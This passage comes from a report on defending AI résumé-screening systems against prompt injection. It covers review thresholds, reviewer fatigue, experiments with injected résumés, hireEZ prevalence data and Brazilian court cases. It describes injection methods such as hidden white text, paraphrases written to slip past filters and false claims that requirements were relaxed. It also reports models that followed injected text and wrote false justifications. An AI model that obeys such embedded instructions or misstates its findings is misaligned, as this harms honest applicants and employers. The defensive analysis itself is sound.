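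The catch rate would probably fall below 0.8, however, because a consistency check misses invented skills. If *s* fell to 0.4, the guardrail would flag 20 of the 50 and the reviewer would recognise 12. With *f* at 1%, precision would be about 17%.

### Checking only favourable verdicts

Applicants normally use injected text to get a better verdict, so an employer could check only the applicants the model shortlists. Suppose it shortlists 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants, including all five with manipulated verdicts. Manipulated verdicts then make up 0.5% of those checked instead of 0.05%. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the guardrail flags four manipulated verdicts and ten others. Precision is 29%, and the 14 reviews take 1.4 hours.

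This saving will be smaller if the guardrail raises false alarms more often about shortlisted applicants than about rejected ones. It may do so, because a shortlisted applicant has more "present" findings, and each one is another chance for a search of the résumé to miss the supporting passage. If all 100 false alarms were about shortlisted applicants, checking only that group would save no review time. The employer should therefore measure *f* separately for shortlisted applicants.

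Checking only favourable verdicts also misses some harm. If someone else's injection pushes a qualified applicant down the list, she has an unfavourable verdict and a clean file, so no one reviews her application. She regains her place only if the guardrail and reviewer catch the person who displaced her and the employer refills the place from the original ranking. An injection can also raise a rejected applicant's score without taking it past the cutoff, which matters if the employer later lowers the cutoff. And if the model marks an applicant down because of injected text, which a résumé tool may have added, no one checks the rejection.

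Alternatively, a person could read all 1,000 shortlisted applications, which would take 100 hours. The table compares the options at a false alarm rate of 1%, with *h* at 0.6 throughout.

| Review policy | Cases reviewed | Hours | Average manipulations stopped, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags among all 10,000 applicants | 104 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| Flags among the 1,000 shortlisted | 14 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
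| Every shortlisted application | 1,000 | 100 | 3.0 |
| Every application | 10,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 |

Reading every shortlisted application takes almost 99 hours longer than reviewing only the flagged ones and stops an average of 0.6 more manipulations. That advantage depends on the reader staying as alert when one application in 200 is manipulated as when four in 14 are. If *h* fell below 0.48, reading everything would stop fewer manipulations than reviewing the flags. Full reading also lets the reader correct the model's ordinary mistakes, a benefit the table leaves out. An employer that wants those corrections anyway can check for manipulation with little extra work.

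### When a review is worth its cost

Whether to review a verdict depends on *p*, the probability that the verdict is manipulated given everything the checks have found. Let *r* be the cost of the review, *d* the cost of delaying an honest applicant, and *M* the cost of letting a manipulation through.

If the employer releases the verdict, the expected cost is *pM*. If it escalates the case, it always pays *r*. With probability 1 − *p* the applicant is honest and the delay costs *d*. With probability *p*(1 − *h*) the verdict is manipulated, the reviewer fails to recognise it, and the employer still pays *M*. Escalation is cheaper when

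*r + (1 − p)d + p(1 − h)M < pM*.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*p > (r + d) ÷ (hM + d)*.

Suppose a six-minute review costs £5, a delay costs £20 and a miss costs £2,000. With *h* at 0.6, the threshold is 25 ÷ 1,220, or about 2%. If the employer knows only that the guardrail flagged the case, *p* equals the guardrail's precision. In the original example, precision is 9% at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, 4% at a rate of 1% and 0.8% at a rate of 5%, so flags are worth reviewing at the first two rates but not the third. The break-even false alarm rate is about 1.9%.

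The result depends heavily on whose losses the employer counts. If *M* covers only a wasted interview, at £300, the threshold rises to 12.5% and none of the three guardrails produces flags worth reviewing. The higher value of *M* makes sense only if it includes the risk of a bad hire or the loss to the displaced applicant. An employer that sets *d* to zero makes the opposite mistake by ignoring the cost to honest applicants. The threshold then falls to 0.4%, and even the flags from the 5% guardrail seem worth reviewing.

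The formula also assumes that reviewers clear every honest applicant. If they wrongly reject 2%, at a cost of £2,000 each, that adds an average of £40 to *d*. The threshold rises to 5.2%, and the guardrail with a 1% false alarm rate no longer qualifies.

An employer can apply the threshold to each check separately. In terms of odds,

*p ÷ (1 − p) = [q ÷ (1 − q)] × (s ÷ f)*.

Suppose a search for leaked instructions catches 20% of manipulations and flags one in 10,000 unmanipulated verdicts. Then *s* ÷ *f* is 2,000, and *p* is about 50%. A check for unusually high scores might catch 50% of manipulations and flag 5% of unmanipulated verdicts, which gives a ratio of 10 and a *p* of 0.5%. A leaked instruction would then justify a review by itself, but an unusually high score would not, even though the score check catches more manipulations.

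### Chow's reject rule

The threshold is a version of a much older rule for when a machine should decline to answer. Chow (1957) studied machines that recognised printed characters and assigned penalties to errors and to rejections, where the machine gives no answer. His 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rejection rule and how errors fall as rejections rise. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states that the machine should decline when the expected penalty for its best answer exceeds the penalty for declining.

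Releasing a screening verdict has an expected cost of *pM*. If reviewers never erred (*h* = 1) and delays cost nothing (*d* = 0), escalating the verdict would cost *r*, and the hiring threshold would reduce to Chow's rule, which is to escalate when *p* > *r* ÷ *M*.

Chow's rule also allows the machine to act alone when it is confident in either direction. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for declining is 0.2 times the penalty for an error. The machine answers "yes" above a probability of 0.8 and "no" below 0.2, and declines in between. A hiring system could reject applicants automatically above some high value of *p*. A flag alone would not justify this in the original example, where precision is 9% at best, far below any such threshold.

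The rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, as Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*. Prompt injection detectors can be both confident and badly wrong. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested several in *From Detection to Decision* on 47,611 examples, 88% of them attacks. At its default setting, one version of Prompt Guard 2 missed 93% of the attacks and gave the missed ones an average 1.1% probability of being attacks. A case with that probability would fall below the 2% threshold and never reach a reviewer.

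Lan and colleagues also sent the most uncertain cases to an LLM reviewer. They had to escalate more than 91.8% of inputs to reduce missed attacks to 1%, and the combined system still blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs. They had set the reviewer to avoid misses almost regardless of how many harmless inputs it blocked, so a more balanced reviewer would have blocked fewer. The mixture of attacks also did not resemble a pool of job applicants.

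An employer that doesn't trust its probabilities, or can't estimate the cost of a miss, can fix the number of reviews instead. With five hours available, it would review the 50 cases with the highest *p*, choosing at random among any that tie for the last places. Franc and colleagues prove that fixing the cost of declining to decide a case and fixing the share of cases decided automatically both lead to a rule with a cutoff on expected cost. If *h* and the costs are the same for every case, the probabilities can all be too low as long as they rank the cases correctly. However, a fixed number of reviews may be too many in a quiet week and too few in a busy one.

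### Deferring to people with limited time

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case the system declines to decide. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which the system also takes into account how well the person is likely to do. In the paper's example, a model that is poor at detecting one type of skin cancer should still make the decision itself, despite its uncertainty, if the doctor is even worse at detecting it.

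A recruiter might recognise 80% of invented skills but only 10% of manipulations that require inspecting the file. With the same costs as before, the threshold for escalating to that recruiter would be 1.5% for invented skills and 11% for file manipulations. Sending file manipulations to someone with the tools to inspect them would raise *h* and lower the threshold.

Reviewers also have limited time each day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) therefore caps the number of cases for each person in each batch, and points out that balancing a workload over a month is not the same as balancing it daily. The 104 flags in the example would take about half an hour a day if they arrived evenly over 20 working days. If half arrived on the closing date, that day's reviews would take more than five hours.

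Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, show that a fixed threshold creates long delays in busy periods and, in quiet periods, leaves reviewers idle while the machine makes mistakes they could have corrected. Their alternative sends a post for review when the expected harm of relying on the machine outweighs the congestion that review would add, which the system estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting.

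*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) calculates a threshold that changes with the length of the queue. The threshold in the hiring formula can also change with the queue if *d* depends on an applicant's place in it. Suppose each place adds £0.20 to the cost of delay. The threshold is then about 0.4% for the first applicant, 2% for the hundredth and 8% for the five-hundredth. Flags from the guardrail with a 5% false alarm rate would be worth reviewing when the queue was empty but not when 100 cases were waiting. While new flags keep arriving, each review also delays later applicants, which raises the threshold further.

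In tests on medical questions, Saketos and colleagues found that taking the experts' queue into account did not help when experts could finish each case before the next arrived. When they could not, it greatly reduced the extra loss from having to learn when to defer. Their system learns the right answer only for the cases it defers, so it starts by assuming that the model is unreliable and defers more cases until reviews show otherwise. An employer could start by escalating more kinds of flag, then drop those that rarely turn out to be correct. With five manipulated verdicts in 10,000, though, it would take many hiring rounds to tell whether poor results were due to the check or to chance.

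### Why reviewers may miss more as the queue grows

Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, and Lykouris and Weng assume that a review reveals the truth. In practice, *h* may fall as flags accumulate, partly because each case gets less time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models people checking AI-generated work while other tasks wait. As the queue grows, it becomes rational for them to let more low- and medium-risk cases through unchecked and to spend less effort even on risky ones.

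In their model, the chance of missing an error falls quickly during the first minutes of a review and then levels off. A curve of the same shape that gives *h* = 0.6 after six minutes is

*1 − h = 0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.231t)*,

where *t* is the review time in minutes. The numbers are again assumptions. Three minutes gives *h* = 0.4, and twelve gives 0.75.

Suppose the employer has 10.4 hours for review, enough to spend six minutes on each of the 104 flags at a 1% false alarm rate. It then makes the guardrail more sensitive, which raises the catch rate from 80% to 95% and the false alarm rate to 5%. The reviewer now has about 505 flags and just over a minute for each, so *h* falls to about 0.2. The guardrail flags 4.75 of the five manipulations instead of four, but the reviewer recognises only 0.9 of them on average, down from 2.4. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found the same pattern in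 a simulation of people approving the actions of AI agents, where escalating more cases beyond a certain point let more dangerous actions through. That result depends on an assumed fatigue curve, not on measurements of real reviewers.

Reviewers may also become less alert because so few flags are correct. With the original catch rate of 0.8, one flag in 26 is a real manipulation at a 1% false alarm rate, and one in 126 at 5%. People searching for something tend to miss it more often when it is rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of this among radiologists and airport security staff. Frequent false alarms can also make people less trusting of an alarm and less willing to respond, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the "cry wolf phenomenon". An employer should therefore measure *h* by mixing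 a few known manipulations into a normal day's flags. A test with half the cases manipulated would probably make the reviewer look better than they are.

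## Controlled experiments on the traces a successful injection leaves

The catch rates in the calculations above were assumptions. Experimenters can measure real ones by comparing each verdict with and without the injected text, but they have to choose suitable injections. The only injections that reach an output guardrail are those that the earlier defences missed, and these are not typical of injections in general.

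### What gets past the earlier defences

Barach's experiment shows how filtering determines which attacks remain. He added instructions to 72 synthetic résumés and left another 32 clean. He delivered the instructions in nine ways, including background-coloured text, file metadata and ordinary visible text. Half of the instructions used well-known wording, and half were paraphrases he wrote to avoid his own filter.

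| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded, out of 72 |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Removing known instruction wording | 44 |
| Removing text that a browser would not display | 24 |
| All filters together | 12 |
| Marking off the résumé, with no filters | 0 |

The filters remove hidden text regardless of its wording, but they remove visible text only if they recognise the wording. Twelve attacks (16.7%) survived all the filters, which equals the number of paraphrased instructions that did not rely on hidden formatting.

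Barach also ran a detector that looks for signs of concealment as well as suspicious wording. It flagged 68 of the 72 manipulated résumés, and the four it missed were all paraphrased instructions in plain visible text. If the employer sends every flagged file to a person, these four are the only attacks that reach the output guardrail without warning. A reviewer who compares the page with the extracted text will find no difference, because the instruction appears in both. Barach argues that applicants face a dilemma, because they can avoid the detector only by putting the instruction where a recruiter might read it. This visibility protects the employer only if the recruiter reads closely enough to notice one odd sentence.

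The detector raised no false alarms on the 32 clean résumés, but with a sample this small, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 9%.

The zero in the last row results from how Barach programmed his simulated screening model. When the model follows an instruction, it returns a score of 100 and a favourable verdict with no reasons, so the experiment cannot show what traces a manipulated verdict would contain.

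Real models respond very differently to separation. Roy and colleagues presented résumés containing instructions in five forms: as plain text, with a warning to treat the résumé only as evidence, and with that warning plus boundary markers, a marker in place of every space, or an encoding of the whole text. The warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a marker in place of every space to the warning made MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro much more resistant, but the same combination failed on Nemotron-3-Ultra. An employer therefore has to test separation on the model it uses, because a low attack success rate on another model is weak evidence about its own.

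### Defences that also reject clean applicants

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, measured how much such defences harm honest applicants. They paired real LinkedIn profiles with real job adverts and asked models to label each pairing a strong match, a potential match or no match. The inserted text took four forms: a direct instruction, hidden keywords, a hidden, invented job, and hidden text claiming that the employer had relaxed its requirements. An attack counted as successful if the applicant's label improved.

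The experiments tested two defences separately and together. One added a rule to the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who was trying to cheat. The other gave the model extra training in pointing out instructions that did not belong in a document.

| Defence | Average attack success | Clean applicants labelled a match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 46.2% |
| Rule in the prompt | 32% | 33.7% |
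| Extra training | 27% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16% | 26.8% |

Mu and colleagues count the falls in the last column as false rejections. With both defences in place, the number of clean applicants labelled a match dropped by about two fifths. Nobody had established the right answers, so some of the applicants who lost the label may have been poor matches all along. When three people with hiring experience labelled 61 of the pairings, all three agreed on only 20. The drop is still a drawback of the defence, because the résumés contained no attack and had not changed.

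All three people agreed that 19 of the applicants were unsuitable. The models rejected these applicants 94.7% of the time without an attack, but with one they upgraded 42.2% of them to a potential or strong match. Injected text can therefore advance clearly unqualified applicants as well as reorder qualified ones.

False claims about relaxed requirements made up about half of all successful attacks without a defence and nearly two thirds with both defences. Their share rose because their success rate fell only from 81% to 41%, while the success rate of each of the other three attacks fell below 10%.

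An output guardrail may be well suited to catching this kind of attack. The consistency check applies the employer's actual requirements, so a claim that they have been relaxed can affect the check only by changing the model's findings. Mu and colleagues could not test this because their models returned only a label, with no findings or reasons to inspect.

### A two-stage detector on real résumés

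Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, describe a detector built at Indeed that checks the résumé rather than the verdict. A small model, trained on real résumés with synthetic injections added, reads every file in about 30 milliseconds and forwards anything suspicious to a larger, more expensive LLM. This resembles an escalation rule, except that the second judge is an LLM rather than a person.

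The test set contained 1,945 real résumés, 168 of them with injected text. With GPT-5-mini as the second judge, the detector caught 165 of the 168 and wrongly flagged about three of the 1,777 clean résumés. The small model alone flagged 3.52% of the clean ones. If people replaced the second judge, 10,000 applications would produce about 350 reviews, or 35 hours of work at six minutes each.

The detector's precision and catch rate both look better than they would in use. Precision was about 98% in a test set where one résumé in 12 contained an injection. Indeed estimates that at least one résumé in 10,000 contains one, and at exactly that rate precision would be about 5.5%. The catch rate was measured on the 168 attacks that Augey and colleagues found with a monitoring system that used an LLM to pick out suspicious résumés, so the test left out any injection that the LLM did not recognise.

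At its default setting, the small model missed 19 of the 168 attacks, all of them short, undisguised requests, typically a single sentence. A more sensitive setting caught most of the 19. GPT-5-mini also missed some of the shortest requests. If Wirth's results are typical, short requests are also the least likely to leave fragments in the output, so the injections that are hardest to find in a résumé may also be the hardest to find in the verdict.

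### New problems in every reversed verdict

The most direct evidence on traces comes from Roy and colleagues. They took 2,191 cases in which a model's ordinary verdict was the opposite of what an attacker wanted, ran the attack, and compared the two outputs. They counted new problems in the justification separately for verdicts the attack reversed and verdicts it did not.

| Model | Reversed verdicts with a new problem | Unchanged verdicts with a new problem |
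|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 42 of 42 | 5 of 491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 of 24 | 3 of 606 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 19 of 19 | 0 of 392 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 609 |
| All four | 93 of 93 (100%) | 8 of 2,098 (0.4%) |

In one example, an unauthorised request turned a rejection into a shortlisting. The model changed its finding on the requirements from "not met" to "met" and wrote a new explanation to match. In another, the verdict changed to a rejection, but the explanation argued for a shortlisting. In a third, the verdict stayed the same but the reasoning changed.

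The researchers judged the justifications knowing what each résumé contained and what the model had said before the attack. The experiment did not test a guardrail, so the 100% and 0.4% in the bottom row are not a guardrail's catch rate and false alarm rate.

Roy and colleagues give the wording of their attacks in an appendix, but they do not explain how they judged whether a justification had a problem, or say how many of the 93 reversals came from text in a résumé and how many from staff requests. Only 4.2% of the attacks in the pool reversed the verdict. Models complied far more often in the unprotected tests (with about 65% of unauthorised staff requests, for example), so most of the pool probably came from prompts with some protection.

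### Why the 100% may follow from the definition

The perfect score in the first column may be a matter of logic. Let *T* be the true findings for a résumé, *F* the findings the model reports, *R* the employer's rule and *V* the verdict. If the reported findings are true (*F = T*) and the verdict follows from them (*V = R(F)*), then *V = R(T)*, which is the correct verdict. So whenever the verdict is wrong,

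*F ≠ T* or *V ≠ R(F)*.

Every wrong verdict with a full set of findings must therefore contain a false finding or a contradiction. If a model claims that someone authorised an exception and nobody did, that claim is also a false finding.

If the ordinary verdict was right, an attack that reversed it made it wrong, so the output had to contain a problem. The result would have been 93 out of 93 however well or badly the outputs concealed that problem. It therefore confirms that the problem is present but doesn't show how easy it is to find.

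The figure could have been lower if some ordinary verdicts had been wrong, because an attack might then have corrected one by accident. In a separate experiment, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted a software engineer every time, even after Roy and colleagues removed the evidence for three required qualifications. An attack that got this applicant rejected would have produced the right verdict, possibly with accurate reasons. Either no such case arose among the 93, or the researchers counted any change in the justification as a problem.

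The argument also applies only when a fixed rule determines the correct verdict, so it doesn't cover a score that rises from 71 to 78 or the order of two qualified applicants.

The 0.4% is not a false alarm rate in the sense used in the calculations above, because all 2,098 unchanged verdicts came from runs with an attack. The experiment did not measure how often honest applicants would be flagged. Also, in the eight cases with a new problem, the attack may well have altered the justification without changing the verdict, so a flag would have been useful.

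The second reason is that the researchers counted only new problems. An employer sees a single output, so they cannot tell new problems from ones the model would have produced anyway. Those are common because models often fail to notice that a required qualification is missing. Shortlisting decisions can be especially insensitive to missing qualifications. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications, Nemotron-3-Ultra shortlisted the applicant less often in only 2 of the 14 jobs.

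Suppose a model wrongly credits one clean applicant in 20 with a qualification they lack. A perfect fact-checker would then flag 5% of clean applicants, the highest of the three false alarm rates in the worked example. Those flags would help the employer correct mistakes, but they would not be evidence of manipulation.

### What an employer could find without the answers

The consistency check can detect contradictions without any knowledge of the applicant, but detecting a false finding requires a person or system to reread the résumé and interpret it correctly.

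Suppose a share *c* of manipulated verdicts contain a contradiction and the rest contain only false findings. If a second reader notices a share *d* of those, then

*catch rate = c + (1 − c)d*.

Roy and colleagues do not report *c*. For *d*, their tests on removed qualifications suggest a rough range of 0.26 to 0.87, depending on the model. If half of the manipulated verdicts contained contradictions, the catch rate would be between 63% and 94%. If none did, it would be between 26% and 87%. The 80% in the worked example is therefore possible, but these experiments don't establish it. The estimate also assumes that the injected text does not mislead the second reader too.

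An employer could get a better estimate by copying how Roy and colleagues built their test résumés. For each of 14 jobs, they started with a résumé that met every requirement. They made seven weaker versions by removing the evidence for one, two or three required qualifications, and seven stronger versions by adding preferred qualifications. Because they knew what each version contained, they could tell whether a finding was true. Résumés built this way would suit the tests with known injections described earlier. To measure false alarms, the employer would also need ordinary applications, since synthetic résumés are tidier than real ones.

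Even with a purpose-built set, experts can disagree with the researchers about the right answer. Fifteen experts compared pairs of versions, and 79.6% of their 186 judgments agreed with the researchers about the effect of the edit. The catch rate on such a set would probably also be higher than the rate for applicants who know which checks the employer uses and adapt to them.

### Three CVs and two versions of one model

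Wirth's case study shows what false findings and contradictions can look like in a full written recommendation. The data science job required a master's degree or a doctorate. The supermarket cashier, whom Wirth named Jonas Becker, had two qualified rivals. Anika Sharma had a doctorate in computational linguistics, and Michael Chen had a relevant master's degree. Both versions of the model recommended Sharma when all the CVs were clean. Both recommended Becker when his CV contained either a simple request to choose him or a detailed request to present his weaknesses as strengths.

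The four letters differ in which of the six checks described earlier would catch them.

| Version and instruction | How the letter supports Becker | Checks most likely to flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, simple | It invents work with Python and a technical career | Evidence |
| Reasoning, simple | It argues that a native German speaker will fit in well | Consistency |
| Standard, detailed | It describes checkout work in the language of business strategy | Consistency |
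| Reasoning, detailed | It does the same and prints part of the instruction | Search for leaked instructions; consistency |

All four letters would pass the format check, because each names one of the three applicants. The consistency check needs a finding for each requirement, and Wirth's models did not have to give any. If they had accurately reported that Becker had no master's degree or doctorate, that finding alone would have contradicted any of the four recommendations. A second score or a statistical baseline would probably flag all four too, because Becker was so far from what the job required. But most real attempts to gain an advantage will involve applicants much closer to the cutoff.

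The cultural-fit letter, which is the hardest of the four to disprove by fact-checking, also described Sharma's research as too narrow. When a model compares applicants directly, an unfair remark about an applicant whose file contains no injection may therefore be a trace of an injection in another applicant's file. A system that assesses applicants one at a time would never produce this kind of trace.

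The reasoning version left a clearer trace outside the letter, in the working text it generated before answering. That text included a statement that it had to make Becker look good and the others look bad. An employer that can see this text could search it for references to instructions, even when the final letter contains none. The search would sometimes fail because a model's written reasoning does not always reveal what determined its answer, as Wirth notes from earlier research.

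Wirth suggests that reasoning makes simple attacks more persuasive and complicated ones easier to spot, but his study can show only that both effects are possible. Mu and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded and found that reasoning usually lowered the rate. On GPT-5 mini, average attack success was about 95% with minimal reasoning and 21% with a high setting. The two results are compatible, because a model that reasons more may resist more attacks but write a better justification when one succeeds. The employer would then have fewer manipulated verdicts to catch but would catch a smaller share of them. Neither study tests this directly, and newer models have replaced several of those involved.

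### When a manipulated verdict looks normal

Becker was an extreme case. A manipulated verdict is harder to recognise when all the applicants are qualified, as in the ranking experiment by Baxi and colleagues. Their results for a sentence of praise support the conclusion that injected text works best among similar applicants, but their results for a direct command only partly support it.

The difference is easier to see when compared with the number of places an applicant could have gained. With ten equal applicants, the average place is 5.5, so an applicant who reaches first place gains 4.5 places on average. In a mixed pool, the five stronger applicants would normally fill the first five places, so they could gain two places on average, while the five weaker applicants could gain seven. The table gives the actual gains with DeepSeek-V3.2 when one applicant's résumé contained injected text.

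| Applicant with the injected text | Possible gain | Gain from praise | Gain from a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal applicants | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Stronger applicant in a mixed pool | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Weaker applicant in a mixed pool | 7 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

Praise produced 92% of the possible gain among equal applicants but only 43% for weaker applicants in a mixed pool. A command moved the applicant almost to the top in every group. GPT-4o-mini was more resistant. Praise had little effect on it, and a command produced about half of the possible gain among equal applicants and 38% for weaker applicants in a mixed pool.

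When applicants are equally qualified, a manipulated ranking can pass nearly every check. Every finding about the person ranked first may be true. The ranking has the right format, the evidence is on the page, and the employer's rule allows any qualified applicant to be at the top. A statistical baseline gives all ten applicants the same predicted score, so it does not favour another order. The model's explanation might still reveal the manipulation by repeating the injected praise. Baxi and colleagues asked for a short justification of each place but did not analyse the answers.

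In a mixed pool, a baseline that counts years of experience would flag someone with five years ranked above several people with ten, but it would also flag honest applicants whose other strengths outweighed their shorter careers. The researchers kept the résumés alike in other respects, so their experiment cannot show how many honest applicants would be flagged.

The remaining check is to compare the ranking with a second one, but chance makes this unreliable. If a model puts ten equal applicants in random order, the same person's place will differ by an average of 3.3 between two runs, so a gain of four places is hard to distinguish from chance. Averaging many runs would remove most of the random variation, but the employer would still need a second ranking that the injected text had not affected, perhaps from another model.

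Using a second model to check the first can flag clean applicants, because models often disagree even when there is no injection. Mu and colleagues compared three models on 463 clean pairings of applicants and jobs, and all three gave the same label in only 21% of cases. A small DeepSeek model labelled 80.3% of the applicants a potential or strong match, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 19.9%. An employer could flag an applicant whenever the screening model finds a match and the checking model does not. With the DeepSeek model screening and Gemini checking, the published figures imply that this rule would flag 61% of clean applicants. With the roles reversed, it would flag about 0.5%, but the DeepSeek model approves so many applicants that it would probably approve most of the manipulated ones too.

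## Observations from working hiring, court and peer-review systems

Files from working systems show what people actually submit, whereas researchers choose the attacks in controlled experiments. However, these files rarely show what effect the hidden text had on a verdict. The largest such collection for hiring is the 196,682 hireEZ résumés that Zhang and colleagues analysed for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium. Brazilian courts are a second source of evidence. Judges there have fined lawyers for hiding instructions in filings, and press reports often explain how the text was found.

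### How hireEZ's two detectors work

The résumés included 83,277 that passed through hireEZ's applicant-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant tracking systems, the databases where companies store applications, and dated back to July 2019.

The first detector looks for text that a person could not see. For each piece of text in the PDF, it measures the font size, how closely the colour matches the background, how much the pixels in the area vary and how much of the area contains ink. It flags text smaller than 4 points, for example, and areas with less than 1.5% ink. About 2% of résumés contain flagged text. An LLM then reads only the flagged passages and classifies each as attempted manipulation or an accident. An instruction in those passages could in principle mislead this LLM too.

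The second detector turns every page into an image and gives the images and the extracted text to a model that can read both. The model looks for words that appear in the text but not in the images. This takes about 25 seconds per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds for the first detector. Running the second detector on the whole collection would have cost about $2,680 instead of $20, so Zhang and colleagues used the first for their main count.

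Both detectors check the file and not the verdict, so their error rates are not those of an output guardrail.

### How accurate the detectors are

Zhang and colleagues compared the detectors on 62,029 résumés from the matching product and checked some of the results by hand. They confirmed a detection only if they found the text where the detector reported it, agreed that it was hard to see, and judged it a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

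| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The estimated precision from these results was 86.1% for the first detector and 92.7% for the second. The second detector's mistakes often came from the model labeling visible text as hidden. The comparison left out résumés that either detector failed to process. Most of these were unusually long and took the second detector too much time.

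The same figures imply false alarm rates of about 0.18% and 0.07%, both lower than the most favourable rate in the worked example. On 10,000 applications, the first detector would produce about 128 flags, of which 18 would be false alarms. Reviewing all the flags at six minutes each would take about 13 hours.

The catch rate is much less certain. The detectors found an estimated 724 genuine cases between them. The hand check of 100 unflagged résumés found none, but with a sample that small, the true rate among unflagged résumés could still be as high as about 3%, or some 1,800 missed cases. The detectors could therefore have caught anywhere from less than a third of the cases to nearly all of them.

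The overlap between the detectors gives a more optimistic estimate. The first detector flagged 517 of the 558 genuine cases that the second found, or 93%. If it caught 93% of all cases, there were about 737 in total and both detectors missed 13. But this assumes that the detectors' misses are unrelated. Both used GPT-5 and looked for differences between the visible page and the extracted text, so they probably miss some of the same cases. Neither looked for instructions in ordinary visible text.

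### How common hidden text is, and how that has changed

In the full collection, the first detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The rate was 1.19% in the matching data and 0.91% in the tracking-system data. Zhang and colleagues call the 1% figure a conservative lower bound because the detector must have missed some cases. But if its precision was 86.1% throughout, about 280 of the 2,030 were false alarms, and the true share is above 1% only if the detector missed more cases than that. Zhang and colleagues measured precision only on the matching data, and the older résumés may contain different accidental artefacts.

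Data injections, most often hidden lists of skills, made up 90.5% of the detections in the matching data and 95.7% in the tracking-system data. The remaining detections were about 139 résumés, or one in 1,400, that contained an instruction to the model. In Duke University's announcement of the study, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Kingery (2026) writes that at least 1% contained "hidden instructions", which overstates the figure more than tenfold.

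About 60% of the instructions combined several techniques, such as telling the model to disregard its task and then dictating an answer. Another 28% were plain requests, the kind that Indeed's small model most often missed. Zhang and colleagues found none of the seemingly nonsensical strings that researchers generate by testing thousands of variations against a model. The detector may have missed some, because its second stage might dismiss such a string as an accident.

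Hidden text in résumés is older than LLM screening. In the tracking-system data, the detection rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023. Most of the hidden text in that period was probably meant for keyword searches. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching data, the rate fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to 1.0% in late 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of being caught caused the decline, but they could not test either explanation.

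According to the paper's abstract, prevalence has "increased noticeably over the past one to two years", which is hard to reconcile with these declines. Kingery reports that the number of manipulated résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. If the share fell by a third over the same period, the matching product must have been handling about ten times as many résumés by the end. Anyone reviewing flags would have had considerably more work, even though the average applicant had become less likely to hide text.

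### What happens after hireEZ detects hidden text

Both detectors now run in hireEZ's production systems, but Zhang and colleagues do not say what happens to a flagged résumé. The system could hold it for review, delete the hidden text, lower the score or show the recruiter a warning. These responses would affect the applicant very differently.

Kingery adds that a person makes all of hireEZ's final screening decisions. This means the model does not reject anyone on its own, but the person might not see the flag, examine the hidden text or open applications near the bottom of a ranked list.

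The study has no data on verdicts or hiring outcomes, so its 1% figure covers only attempts. One co-author, Neil Gong, says in the announcement that such attacks "would have been completely effective" a few years ago, but this is his expectation, not a result of the study. Another, Tianlong Chen, was hireEZ's chief AI scientist during the data collection. Outsiders can examine the detectors' code but cannot repeat the count, because privacy rules and contracts prevent the release of the résumés.

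Paul Lee, chief executive of the California captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job, according to the HR news site People Matters, which summarises reporting by Business Insider. The text was an instruction to AI systems to rate the applicant as highly qualified. People Matters does not explain how Lee noticed it, or say whether a model had screened the application first. If one had, its favourable rating might have been the reason the application reached him.

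People Matters also quotes a recruiter who doubts that the tactic helps, because recruiters often work through applications in batches and stop once they have enough good candidates. The objection holds if recruiters read applications in order of arrival, but if a model has ranked the applications, stopping early makes a high rank more valuable.

### How Brazilian courts found hidden instructions

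On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers whose petition contained white text telling any AI to respond to it superficially and leave its documents unchallenged. The fine was 10% of the value of their client's claim. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, gives that value as R$842,500.87, so the fine was about R$84,000, or $16,000.

According to Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026), the labour courts' AI system, Galileu, detected the white text while processing the petition, and the court changed the font colour to read it. Sagin attributes the detection to the court's own analysis of the file. According to the ruling, as quoted in translation in Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, the court identified the text while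 processing the petition through the system, which is compatible with both accounts.

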